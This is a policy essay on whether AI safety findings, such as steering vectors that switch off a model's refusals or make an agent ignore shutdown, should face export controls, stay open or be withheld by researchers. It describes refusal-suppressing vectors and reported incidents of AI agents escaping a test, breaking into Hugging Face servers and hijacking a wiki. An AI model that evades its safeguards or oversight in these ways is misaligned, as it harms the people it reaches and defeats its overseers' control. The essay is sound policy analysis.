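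SABER also concerns robustness against an enemy, not resistance to the machine's own operators. An army would want an agent that ignores a forged order to stop but obeys a real one. Safety researchers face a version of the same problem when they try to teach an agent to tell human correction from an obstacle, so a good solution would interest both them and the army. DARPA's documents contain no evidence that anyone has yet used a finding from interpretability or shutdown research in a weapon.

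Making a published attack work on the battlefield may also take a lot of work. DARPA notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in controlled settings, often with full access to the model's weights, and that the results may be misleading about what would work in the field. *SABER*, DARPA's summary of the programme, describes the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as largely unknown. If the Pentagon needs eighteen months of field exercises to find out which published attacks work, a rival army would presumably have to do some testing too.

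The programme also shows that governments can restrict findings without putting them on an export control list. DARPA classes SABER as "non-fundamental" research, so participants, including universities, must get DARPA's approval before publishing. The field exercises require a Secret clearance or higher. Researchers accept these terms when they take the funding. An export control on similar findings would also apply to people who had not accepted funding or signed anything, and its supporters would need to show that those people's work is dangerous enough to justify the control.

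### Trying to write the rule

An export licence needs a category, and somebody at a university has to be able to read the category and work out whether a file is in it. A category for safety findings might start, as control lists usually do, from a listed item, in this case an AI model. The wording here is only an illustration:

> Software, numerical parameters and unpublished instructions specially designed to make a controlled AI model (a) answer harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse, or (b) continue a task after an authorised person has told it to stop.

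The case for legal control is fairly narrow. It doesn't cover steering vectors that make a model cheerful, for instance, or most of the research in the previous section. It also faces a different problem with each of the four kinds of research output.

A control limited to instructions would not cover general theory, such as the claim that jailbroken requests produce activations resembling those of harmless ones. Exempting most theory seems right, but this would also exempt the short, portable insights that supporters of control worry about most. Adding "knowledge useful for" the same purposes would cover those insights, along with a large part of the field.

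Most methods also fall outside the controls. The four steps for making a steering vector are the same whether the behaviour is cheerfulness or refusal, so they are not specially designed for harm and would normally fail the "required" test too. A drafter could cover methods adapted to shutdown, but Davaripour's method would then be among the first to need a licence, and reversing the sign of its vector is all that separates the forbidden use from the protective one.

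The "specially designed" test fails for code. Goyal and Daumé wrote software to stop models refusing innocent requests, and it also made the models worse at resisting jailbreaks. Its purpose would exempt it from control, but anyone with a harmful purpose could describe the code in the same way. A drafter might instead control code by its measured effect, covering any that lowers a model's safety score on jailbroken requests by 0.2 or more. The difference-of-averages method lowered the score by 0.28 on Llama 8B but by only 0.15 or 0.16 on the other three models, so the code would need a licence only for Llama 8B. A researcher would have to run the attack to learn whether the law applied, and a colleague who tried the same code on a new model could get a different answer.

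Parameters fit the definition best. A steering vector that switches off refusal in one named model is a specific file with a clear use, and an official could test it. For an open-weight model, though, requiring a licence would protect very little, because a competent stranger can often make the same file with little effort. The case is stronger for closed models. A file that disables the safeguards of a leading company's model could do real damage if someone had stolen the weights, and this category is narrow enough to license.

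But the company is usually the only lawful holder of such a file and already has strong commercial reasons to keep it private. Someone who stole the file would not apply for a licence to export it. In practice, the company would most often need a licence to show the file to its own foreign employees, or to testers abroad who were checking whether the safeguards worked.

The draft agreement offers a way around the problem of definition by creating a middle tier of research that may continue if officials can monitor it. Officials would need to decide only which projects to watch, and a mistake would mean some paperwork and delay for a researcher, not the loss of the project. But they would still see a great many harmless papers for each one worth stopping, and would have to recognise that one from an early draft.

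## The case for keeping safety research open

When an official wrongly holds back a draft, other people lose whatever benefit the paper would have brought. Supporters of openness expect this to happen often, because most safety papers are harmless and the people who could use them work in many companies and countries. These supporters would keep the American default of leaving fundamental research unrestricted, which dates to a 1985 presidential directive.

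Supporters of open safety research can accept that some findings could be misused. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call interpretability methods "inherently dual-use" but still reject restricting the research. If researchers publish how a model refuses dangerous requests, attackers with access to the model can write requests that don't trigger the refusal. A method for correcting a factual error in a model can also introduce one. But Barez and colleagues think openness lets others check and repeat results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They treat dual use as a problem to address in how people deploy and evaluate the research.

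They make this case in a single paragraph, which doesn't mention export law. They say that understanding complex systems has often strengthened attack and defence together, but they give no historical example. Although they argue against restricting the field, they say individual researchers should sometimes avoid publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour. They also say that anyone who finds a flaw in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before releasing the details.

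### Who catches the mistakes

A company may release a model because of a safety claim, so a wrong claim can do real damage. Barez and colleagues describe how an honest team could make one. The team might report finding no "deception circuit", meaning no set of components that together produce deception, after examining only 30 percent of the model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70 percent. Tools can also fail unnoticed, with no error message. For example, a steering vector that suppresses abusive language in tests may do nothing about new slang or another language.

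The survey includes a good example of researchers correcting each other. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how neural networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as one shuffle of a deck followed by another. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. The later teams could start from a published explanation without anyone having to select them in advance.

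However, nobody would have put a card-shuffling network on a control list, and nobody was relying on the first explanation to keep a dangerous model safe. The example shows that a mistake in careful work on a network's internals can go uncorrected for a year or two, but not that the correction had to happen in public.

A government could license a few dozen qualified reviewers, give them the draft and the code, and keep both from everyone else. This would catch some errors, and it may be sensible for a file that disables a leading model's safeguards. Its weakness as a general system is that someone must pick the reviewers before knowing where the mistake is, and a company selling a model would presumably want a say in the choice.

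When a published result comes from a closed model, outsiders can only try the method on another model and hope that the result carries over. For claims about the leading companies' own models, giving outside researchers access to those models may matter more than publishing the paper.

### The people who would need a licence

Export controls apply well before a paper exists. Under the deemed-export rule, a control on some class of safety findings would divide research groups by immigration status while the research was still under way.

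In June 2026, the US government restricted the use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos. The order applied to the company's own employees, many of whom are foreign nationals (Albergotti, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), Anthropic had to stop its foreign staff from using the two models, and began restoring access only after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials had earlier suggested a general ban on foreign employees using the most advanced models at American AI companies, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

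About 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Just Security uses this figure, the usual estimate of how many researchers a control could exclude. But it includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied overseas, none of whom would need a licence, so the share of "foreign persons" in the legal sense must be lower.

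Other figures have similar problems. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* reports that 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields come from abroad. An article in Lawfare uses citizenship, which is closer to the legal test, and reports that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in these fields, but some of them will be permanent residents. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) classifies researchers by the country of their first degree. At the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI, 31 percent of authors working at US institutions had an American first degree and 27 percent had a Chinese one.

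The newest data, from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), cover more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors. Among those working in the United States, the share with a first degree from China had risen by four percentage points since 2022. None of these figures is specific to safety research, but they make it likely that a licence requirement would affect a large part of the field, especially students.

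Just Security published the best answer to this argument. For decades, defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreigners around controlled technology by using "technology control plans", written procedures that set out who may see what. An AI company could do the same, with stricter checks for employees who have more access. For most employees, it would check only their immigration status and whether they are on government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models would face questions about their contacts abroad, and the few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would be investigated more closely. Because a model can generate controlled information on request, the company would log employees' prompts and the model's responses.

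Vetting would work reasonably well inside a company, which knows who its employees are. It would be much harder for two universities and a volunteer in another country who share code online. It also leaves out Chinese nationals, the largest foreign group. They have no licence exception comparable to those for partner countries' nationals, so each would need an individual licence for controlled work and would have to stay away from it while the application was pending. If the work fell under the ITAR, the government's policy would be to refuse the licence.

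The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many in Silicon Valley fear Chinese employees could pass secrets to Beijing. Its example is a 2023 theft in which a hacker broke into OpenAI's messaging system and stole design details. A rule about employees' nationality would not have prevented this. Sheehan, quoted in the same article, thinks the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage.

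Sheehan and Zhuang's data give some support to this view. They traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions six years later. Ten had gone to work in China. Even that small group matters, because one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the world's best open-weight models. Yang learned a good deal at an American university and took it home without stealing anything. An export control on research would try to stop this kind of transfer, at the risk of driving away some of the 87 who stayed.

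Exclusion also does less to slow China than it once would have. The Carnegie Endowment found that 41 percent of the 2025 authors worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 and 46 percent in 2022. In *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hsiao (2026) reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study that found China now produces leading researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) concedes that limiting access may weaken China, but regards the ability to attract and keep foreign talent as the main American advantage.

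### CSET's advice and what happened to it

After a 2018 law told the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies, CSET assessed the options for AI. It advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and datasets without military use. It thought such controls were unlikely to work and could harm American competitiveness and the government's relations with AI companies and researchers. It saw value in controlling trained algorithms, highly specialised software and militarily sensitive data, but thought existing rules already covered them. It preferred controls on AI chipmaking equipment, which only a few companies in allied countries could produce.

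The government did go on to rely mainly on hardware controls, restricting China's access to advanced chips, with mixed results. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the Chinese company DeepSeek still released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, and that American prosecutors later broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips.

In June 2026 the government also required a licence for two general-purpose models, which was roughly what CSET had advised against. The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. One episode can't settle whether controls on software are workable, but CSET's worry about harm to American companies looks justified in this case.

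CSET's categories also no longer fit these models well. Fable 5 is trained, which would make it a reasonable target for controls, but it is also general-purpose, which would make it a poor one. The categories fit research findings better. The four-step recipe for a steering vector is close to an untrained algorithm, so CSET's reasons for not controlling such algorithms apply to it. A finished vector that turns off refusals in one specific model is trained and has a narrow use, so CSET's advice offers little support for keeping it open.

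Gomes adds that restricting access can move a risk to where nobody is monitoring it. People who can't get a model through auditable channels turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or tools they run in private. In a 2025 survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. Gomes is writing about model weights, though, and the argument is weaker for research. An office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot risks very little, while a scientist who circulates a controlled paper could lose a career or go to prison. Most scientists would probably stop circulating such papers, and defenders would lose the work altogether.

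### Gaining from a rival's safer AI

Safety knowledge may be different from weapons designs, which governments keep secret because a rival's better weapon makes them worse off. If a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent that copies itself across the internet, Americans are in danger too, so they benefit from a technique that prevents this even if only the Chinese company uses it.

The usual precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared its basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything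 sensitive about the weapons. The precedent is a limited guide, since Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer*, calls the historical record of such help mixed and argues that features of the technology affect whether one state can assist another.

The case for sharing safety research with a rival country depends on whether sharing prevents more harm than it causes by improving the rival's military AI. Suppose an accident with country B's AI would do country A 100 units of harm, and a safety finding would lower the chance of the accident from 10 percent to 6 percent. Sharing the finding would then reduce A's expected harm by 4 units. If it also improved B's military AI in a way that did A 3 units of harm, sharing would still be worthwhile, but at 5 units it would not. Nobody has reliable values for these numbers, so the practical question is which kinds of safety research help a rival least with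 anything other than safety.

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four risks of working with a rival on each of four kinds of work, which were verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed practices, for instance for reporting accidents. Infrastructure is shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

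| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

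Bucknall and colleagues, who made these judgements, include Barez and two others who worked on the November 2026 survey, so the two papers are not fully independent support for openness. They give no ratings for interpretability or robustness. Their closest passage is about systems that monitor and control a deployed model. They think rivals could work together on evaluating these systems with less risk than on evaluating the models directly.

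Different outputs of interpretability research would probably get different ratings. A general claim about how models work reveals no state secret and gives a foreign partner nothing to sabotage. A rival would learn something about a closed model from parameters fitted to it. Any finding might also make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers regard it as a safety technique, but it also improved the models' performance.

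The shared-benefit argument is weakest for robustness research. A permissive action link stops a nuclear weapon from going off without orders but doesn't help it reach a target. A method that keeps a drone's vision system working when someone tries to fool it makes the drone less likely to hit a school by mistake, but also more likely to hit its intended target. DARPA's interest in robust battlefield AI suggests that armed forces would value the second effect highly. The argument is therefore fairly strong for findings that help people notice or stop a failing system, but much weaker for findings that keep a system working under attack.

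### Publication as speech

The remaining argument is legal, and it would hold even if openness had some bad consequences. The First Amendment protects scientific writing, and a law requiring a licence to publish is the kind of restriction that American courts distrust most.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, applied this tradition to AI in a June 2026 statement about the order on Anthropic's models. In the 1990s, EFF challenged export controls on encryption software in litigation that helped establish that code can be protected speech. In the 2026 statement, it argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. It called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" and especially suspect when a government imposes them unilaterally and without clear and fair standards. It noted that other models with similar hacking abilities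 faced no such controls, and left open whether the order was a punishment for Anthropic or a misguided security measure.

The worry about abuse seems at least as serious for research. A safety paper may show that a model the government uses is unreliable, or that a favoured company's safeguards don't work. An official with the power to license that paper could delay it for months without refusing it. The statement is about access to models, though, and doesn't discuss research findings. EFF also concedes that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation, as long as the rules are rational and even-handed.

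The speech argument has limits. The First Amendment binds only the American government, so it doesn't stop an employer from keeping a method secret or another country from passing its own controls. Its protection also varies across the four kinds of research output. It is strongest for papers of general theory, which are plainly expression. Code is less clear, because it both communicates ideas and does things when somebody runs it. Protection is most doubtful for model-specific parameters such as a steering vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers from which a human reader can learn almost nothing.

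## The case for restraint by researchers themselves

The First Amendment protects researchers' right to publish but doesn't oblige them to, and supporters of restraint want them to hold back when a finding looks dangerous. A researcher who finds a way to weaken a model's safeguards knows about it months before any official could, and probably understands it better. She can publish the paper but withhold a single file, or show a draft to a few people and ask whether it worries them. Voluntary restraint doesn't require a legal definition that separates harmful steering vectors from harmless ones, and it doesn't exclude foreign colleagues from the work.

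People who want the law kept out of research can still accept voluntary restraint. Barez and colleagues oppose restrictions on interpretability but want researchers to leave out some details, and in the 1980s some cryptographers voluntarily sent their papers to the government for review. Supporters of legal control point out that voluntary restraint leaves the decision with the author, who may gain from publishing a paper even if it does far more harm to the world.

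### Two different worries

Texts that recommend restraint often conflate two worries. One is that someone could misuse a finding to strip a model's safeguards or make an agent ignore its operators. The other is that a finding could help AI companies build more powerful models before anyone knows how to make them safe. Researchers usually call this a worry about "capabilities", meaning what a model can do.

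Researchers may withhold a finding to keep criminals or hostile governments from misusing it, or to keep ordinary engineers who mean no harm from using it to build more capable networks. Because these are different people, a precaution against one danger can make the other worse. For example, telling a developer about a flaw before publishing it helps prevent misuse, but it can also advance capabilities if the finding would make the developer's next model much stronger.

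Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, draws an analogy with biosecurity. Making a deadlier virus to study defences against it is a bad bet, because the virus will certainly exist but the vaccine may not. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses is a better bet, because it protects people without anyone building something new and dangerous. Hobbhahn thinks many interpretability tools resemble the vaccine, since a good tool would immediately help people spot a dangerous model, while using its findings to build a stronger model would take further work.

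In this comparison, the biological attacker wants to spread a disease, but the AI counterparts are mostly companies that want a better product. How much extra work those companies would need has little bearing on whether a steering vector that switches off refusals would help a criminal.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) sets out a procedure for deciding what to release. Chan recalled in a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study* that one reason for writing the paper with Hobbhahn was H3, a new design for language models. People in AI safety had worried on Twitter that H3 was an advance in capabilities that came out of interpretability research.

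Hobbhahn and Chan think publishing is normally good. It lets people outside a small circle build on the work, gives newcomers a way to get noticed, and makes authors more careful because strangers will read the result. They would withhold a finding only if it advances capabilities more than alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

They describe three ways an interpretability finding could advance capabilities. It might directly improve a network, though they knew of no case of this. It might give somebody else an idea; two papers on improving models had cited Anthropic's work on "induction heads", components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, as a core motivation. Or interpretability tools might speed up everyday engineering by quickly showing whether a model has learned what its trainers wanted.

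Two papers are not many for a whole field, and Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that most progress in AI has come from broad insights and trial and error. This doesn't reassure them much, because they think a tool good enough to help a lot with safety would probably help a lot with capabilities too. The lack of harm might only mean that the tools weren't yet very useful. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect a few findings to account for most of the field's benefits and harms, so a researcher who has safely published several minor results has learned little about whether to publish a major one.

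Under their procedure, the researcher estimates how much a finding would help alignment and how much it would help capabilities, and then picks an audience. They list four, from smallest to largest:

- a private document for a few trusted people, who usually don't include newcomers;
- a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, websites where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment;
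- a paper on arXiv, the public server where researchers post papers, which is the least that academics will recognise as research;
- a paper at a major conference.

Findings with a high potential to advance AI capabilities should go only to a trusted circle at first. Basic insights into how networks work are the riskiest, because they could change how everyone designs or trains a model. Methods for detecting something inside a model carry less risk, and one more example of a known mechanism carries very little. Researchers who are unsure should ask someone more senior. Hobbhahn and Chan tell people working on a first project without a mentor not to worry too much.

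Taken literally, the procedure barely covers misuse. A vector that switches off refusals does not make a model more capable, so a researcher could post it online and still comply with the procedure. The proposal also has no rule for when to let more people see a result, or for what to do if the people who have seen it disagree. A secret lasts only until somebody else makes the same discovery. If ten groups reach a result independently and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping it private, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

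Some of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought the decision about whether to publish came too late. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that if publishing a result would do harm, its author should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper agreed that avoiding such work is often best, and added that anyone who does take it on should have no stake in any resulting profits. Avoiding the work is stricter than withholding the results, but it is easier in one way because nobody has to keep a secret.

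### Going private before the field succeeds

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, supports the research and guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. He thinks making the research private now would slow the field's growth. But if the field gets good enough to matter, he expects researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they can make powerful AI safe. They would have to start working in private before that point.

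Soares proposes a network across organisations so that researchers do not have to work alone. Its members would promise not to use what they learn to advance AI capabilities, and would share freely with one another. He accepts that secrecy slows research. He also thinks it is much more urgent to keep private any work aimed directly at capabilities, and he leaves it to researchers to weigh the costs. MIRI had already adopted a version of this policy in 2018, when it announced that its results would stay internal unless somebody decided to release them.

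Soares does not say how researchers could tell when the time for restraint has come. The field has certainly advanced since 2023, and Anthropic's production monitors now draw on it, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still released their natural language autoencoders publicly.

The best objection in the replies came from a commenter called 1a3orn, who argued that secrecy seems to do little harm only to people who imagine a single great insight will solve interpretability. Software gets good because thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. Ten improvements of 10 percent each make a tool about 2.6 times as good, while a closed group that managed only three of them would have a tool 1.3 times as good. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months early if it meant that everyone could and did look inside their models.

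People replying to Hobbhahn and Chan have also argued that a paper that helps both capabilities and interpretability should speed up interpretability more, because far fewer people work on it. If the paper saved each field the work of ten researchers, that would be a tenth of the work in a field of a hundred people but a thousandth in a field of ten thousand.

Another commenter doubts that anybody can sort the findings by purpose. They expect knowledge about networks to be "all one tech tree", just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into a part for bombs and a part for reactors. People might learn which purpose an insight served only years after its publication. The commenter meant this as a reason for caution, but it is equally a problem for restraint, which depends on researchers being able to tell the purposes apart.

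Deciding who belongs in the trusted network may be the hardest problem. Commenters described Anthropic as the biggest publisher of interpretability research, and Anthropic also builds some of the most capable models. Some guessed that its interpretability team felt pressure to produce work useful to the rest of the company, while others guessed that the team chose its research almost freely, but nobody offered much evidence. In both cases, a finding kept inside an AI company is still available to the engineers who build its models. Keeping it there may hide it from criminals and competitors, but does little for someone who worries about capabilities. Soares's network would need some employees to withhold findings from their own employer, which their contracts presumably forbid.

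### What researchers can hold back

Releasing code while withholding a model's parameters is a mild form of restraint. Goyal and Daumé did this in their work on overrefusal because vectors that make models easier to jailbreak could help people misuse them. They also reported only overall safety scores and left out examples of the harmful answers. Developers can still learn about the jailbreak risk and check it for themselves.

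Withholding the finished vector files gives fairly little protection. Goyal and Daumé name their datasets, give the number of training examples and list the five steering strengths they tried, from 0.5 to 4. With the code as well, a competent person could make similar vectors, so withholding the files mainly stops people who would use a vector but wouldn't bother to make one. That still seems worth doing, since it inconveniences honest researchers very little. It has no effect on capabilities, because the ideas are all in the paper.

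In a staged release, researchers publish part of their work, watch what people do with it and then decide whether to release the rest. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, starting with a small version in February and ending with the full one in November. For a safety finding, the stages might be the general claim, then the code, then the parameters. Waiting is useful only if someone is looking for misuse and outsiders can't easily reproduce what was withheld. The second condition is harder to meet for a steering vector, which can take minutes to fit, than for the full GPT-2, which cost tens of thousands of dollars to train from scratch.

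The practice of notifying developers comes from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to fix them. Barez and colleagues want researchers to treat flaws in deployed AI models in a similar way. This works best for closed models, because the company can fix the model on its own servers for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

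Researchers may also not know whom to tell. The weakness Goyal and Daumé found affects models from three companies and appears when someone steers them. The people who most need the warning may be people the researchers don't know who are running modified copies, and the only practical way to reach them is to publish.

Companies can also let selected outsiders see what they won't make public. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that OpenAI then gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access. Critics thought METR had received too little time and access to investigate properly, but it published a detailed report in late August. In September, OpenAI's chief executive,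 Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices.

Sharing a finding only with vetted outsiders can guard against misuse while still letting some people check it for mistakes. It can also guard against the spread of capabilities, provided the outsiders don't build models themselves. But the company picks the outsiders, decides how much they see and can stop inviting them.

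Internal review gives the company even more control. Somebody other than the authors reads a draft and can ask for cuts, a delay or no publication. A good reviewer would consider misuse, capabilities and trade secrets separately, but outsiders can't tell which of them kept a paper from being published. Accepting a review that can block publication may also mean losing the legal exclusion for fundamental research.

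Conferences ask for much less. In 2025, NeurIPS required authors to state in a checklist whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer no and explain why. The question would cover a model trained to produce dangerous material, but it might not cover a paper explaining how a model's refusals work, since such a paper might release neither data nor a model.

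### When the employer decides

A company may want to keep a finding private for reasons unrelated to safety. The finding might embarrass the company or help a competitor, and the company can call it "sensitive information" in either case. This is the main objection to leaving the decision to laboratories, and a dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 strengthened it.

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shortly before the news broke on October 1. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives OpenAI's and Balesni's accounts of why. OpenAI said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting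 safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Their accounts differ considerably. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, describes the other two cases.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, checked with his managers, and coordinated with board members and senior executives. Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

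OpenAI has not published its evidence. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and that it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had an ordinary security reason to care who saw it.

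Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. An AI company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and neither account suggests that the three lost their jobs over a research paper. If Wang's account is complete, her dismissal had little to do with sharing research. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI suppresses safety findings.

The rules appear to have been unclear to at least some of the people who had to follow them. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and they ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Restraint by researchers works badly under those conditions, because an employee who doesn't know what is allowed will probably be overcautious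 and may not ask an outside expert whether a finding is dangerous.

The law gives such an employee little protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their own company. It does not protect those who go to the press or private outsiders, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't. He took no position on whether the firings were right. The first step in Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure is to send a risky draft to a few trusted people, some at other organisations. An employee who sent a draft outside the company without permission could lose their job and have no legal remedy.

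OpenAI's handling of another incident is stronger evidence for the objection. According to Nolan, its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. A company that delays bad news about its agents might also delay a paper explaining why they misbehave, although an incident is different from a research finding.

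Some information is both a trade secret and a safety warning. On September 1, The Information published an article about security concerns over the technique behind OpenAI's latest Astra model. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the story, but they agree that the leading models are becoming harder to monitor and want companies to stop making this worse. If a new design makes a model both better and harder to monitor, the company has a fair claim to keep the design secret, but other companies and the public have good reason to know that the model is harder to monitor. A reviewer who withholds both facts can truthfully say that the paper contained sensitive information.

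Companies could make such decisions easier to trust by publishing their review rules, recording whether misuse, capabilities or commercial value caused a delay, and setting a date to reconsider the paper. They could also let an outsider read the papers they refuse. Casper's condition, that people who do risky research should have no stake in the profits, would be sensible for reviewers too, although it would rule out anyone who holds shares in the company.

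## Whether present export law reaches these findings

Most findings about interpretability or steering need no export licence at present, because nothing on the Commerce Control List clearly covers them. BIS can change that by issuing a rule.

How the EAR apply to a finding depends on whether it is technology or software in the legal sense, whether the list covers it, whether anybody has published it and, if not, whether it comes from research whose authors intend to publish it. A finding that meets either of the last two conditions is outside the EAR, even if the list covers it.

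### Technology and the list

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, information that doesn't meet the definition of "technology" is generally outside the EAR. The definition covers only necessary information, so much general theory probably fails it. For example, Gurnee and colleagues argue that models keep a small set of representations available for deliberate reasoning, but nobody needs to know this to build or run a model. A procedure for switching off refusals comes closer to meeting the definition, because somebody who wants a model without refusals needs that procedure or another like it. The question is simpler for code, because the EAR treats software as an item in its own right.

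The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the American version of the "required" test. The EAR define "required" technology as only the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance.

Whether a safety finding could be "required" therefore depends on how BIS describes the listed model. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule covering the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A steering vector doesn't change how many operations went into training, so it could hardly be responsible for a model reaching that threshold. If an entry instead covered models that write working malware on request, a vector that switches off refusals might be what makes a model do so, and the entry could then cover the vector too. This is an inference from the definition, not a ruling by BIS.

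BIS can add entries quickly. Its temporary 0Y521 series covers items it wants to control while it works out a permanent classification. A 2018 law also lets it control "emerging and foundational" technologies. When the government first considered using that power, universities worried about losing students. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) quotes Steve Eisner, Stanford's export compliance director, who thought accepting controlled work could deter top foreign applicants.

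In June 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule called "Critical Technologies Controls" under the same law. *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) quotes the official description, which names no technologies. Even if a new entry named steering vectors, it wouldn't apply to one that somebody had already posted for everyone to download.

### Safety tests that produce controlled biology

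Present export law reaches some AI safety findings because of the subject matter of model outputs. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, examine tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a tester gets a model to produce unpublished instructions for making ricin or Nipah virus, the transcript may be controlled technology. This could be true even if all the model's training data was public, because the model may have combined public information into something new.

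Sharing the transcript with a foreign colleague could then require a licence. The EAR allow certain biological technologies to be exported without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials. Sharing the transcript with a British or Canadian colleague may therefore not require a licence, but sharing it with a Chinese colleague usually would. The ITAR, which cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, are harder to satisfy. Their exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

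Getting permission can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests within weeks. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to explain how the rules apply and to create a narrow exemption for approved testers. They would keep the controls, because a company that could be liable when its public model gives controlled information to foreigners has a reason to test the model first.

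The same problem could affect steering research. If a group tests a refusal-suppressing vector by asking a model about pathogens, the vector is probably not on the control list, but some of the model's answers may be. Leaving harmful answers out of the paper, as Goyal and Daumé did, is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it doesn't settle the export question, because the group still has the answers and may include foreign students.

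### What counts as published

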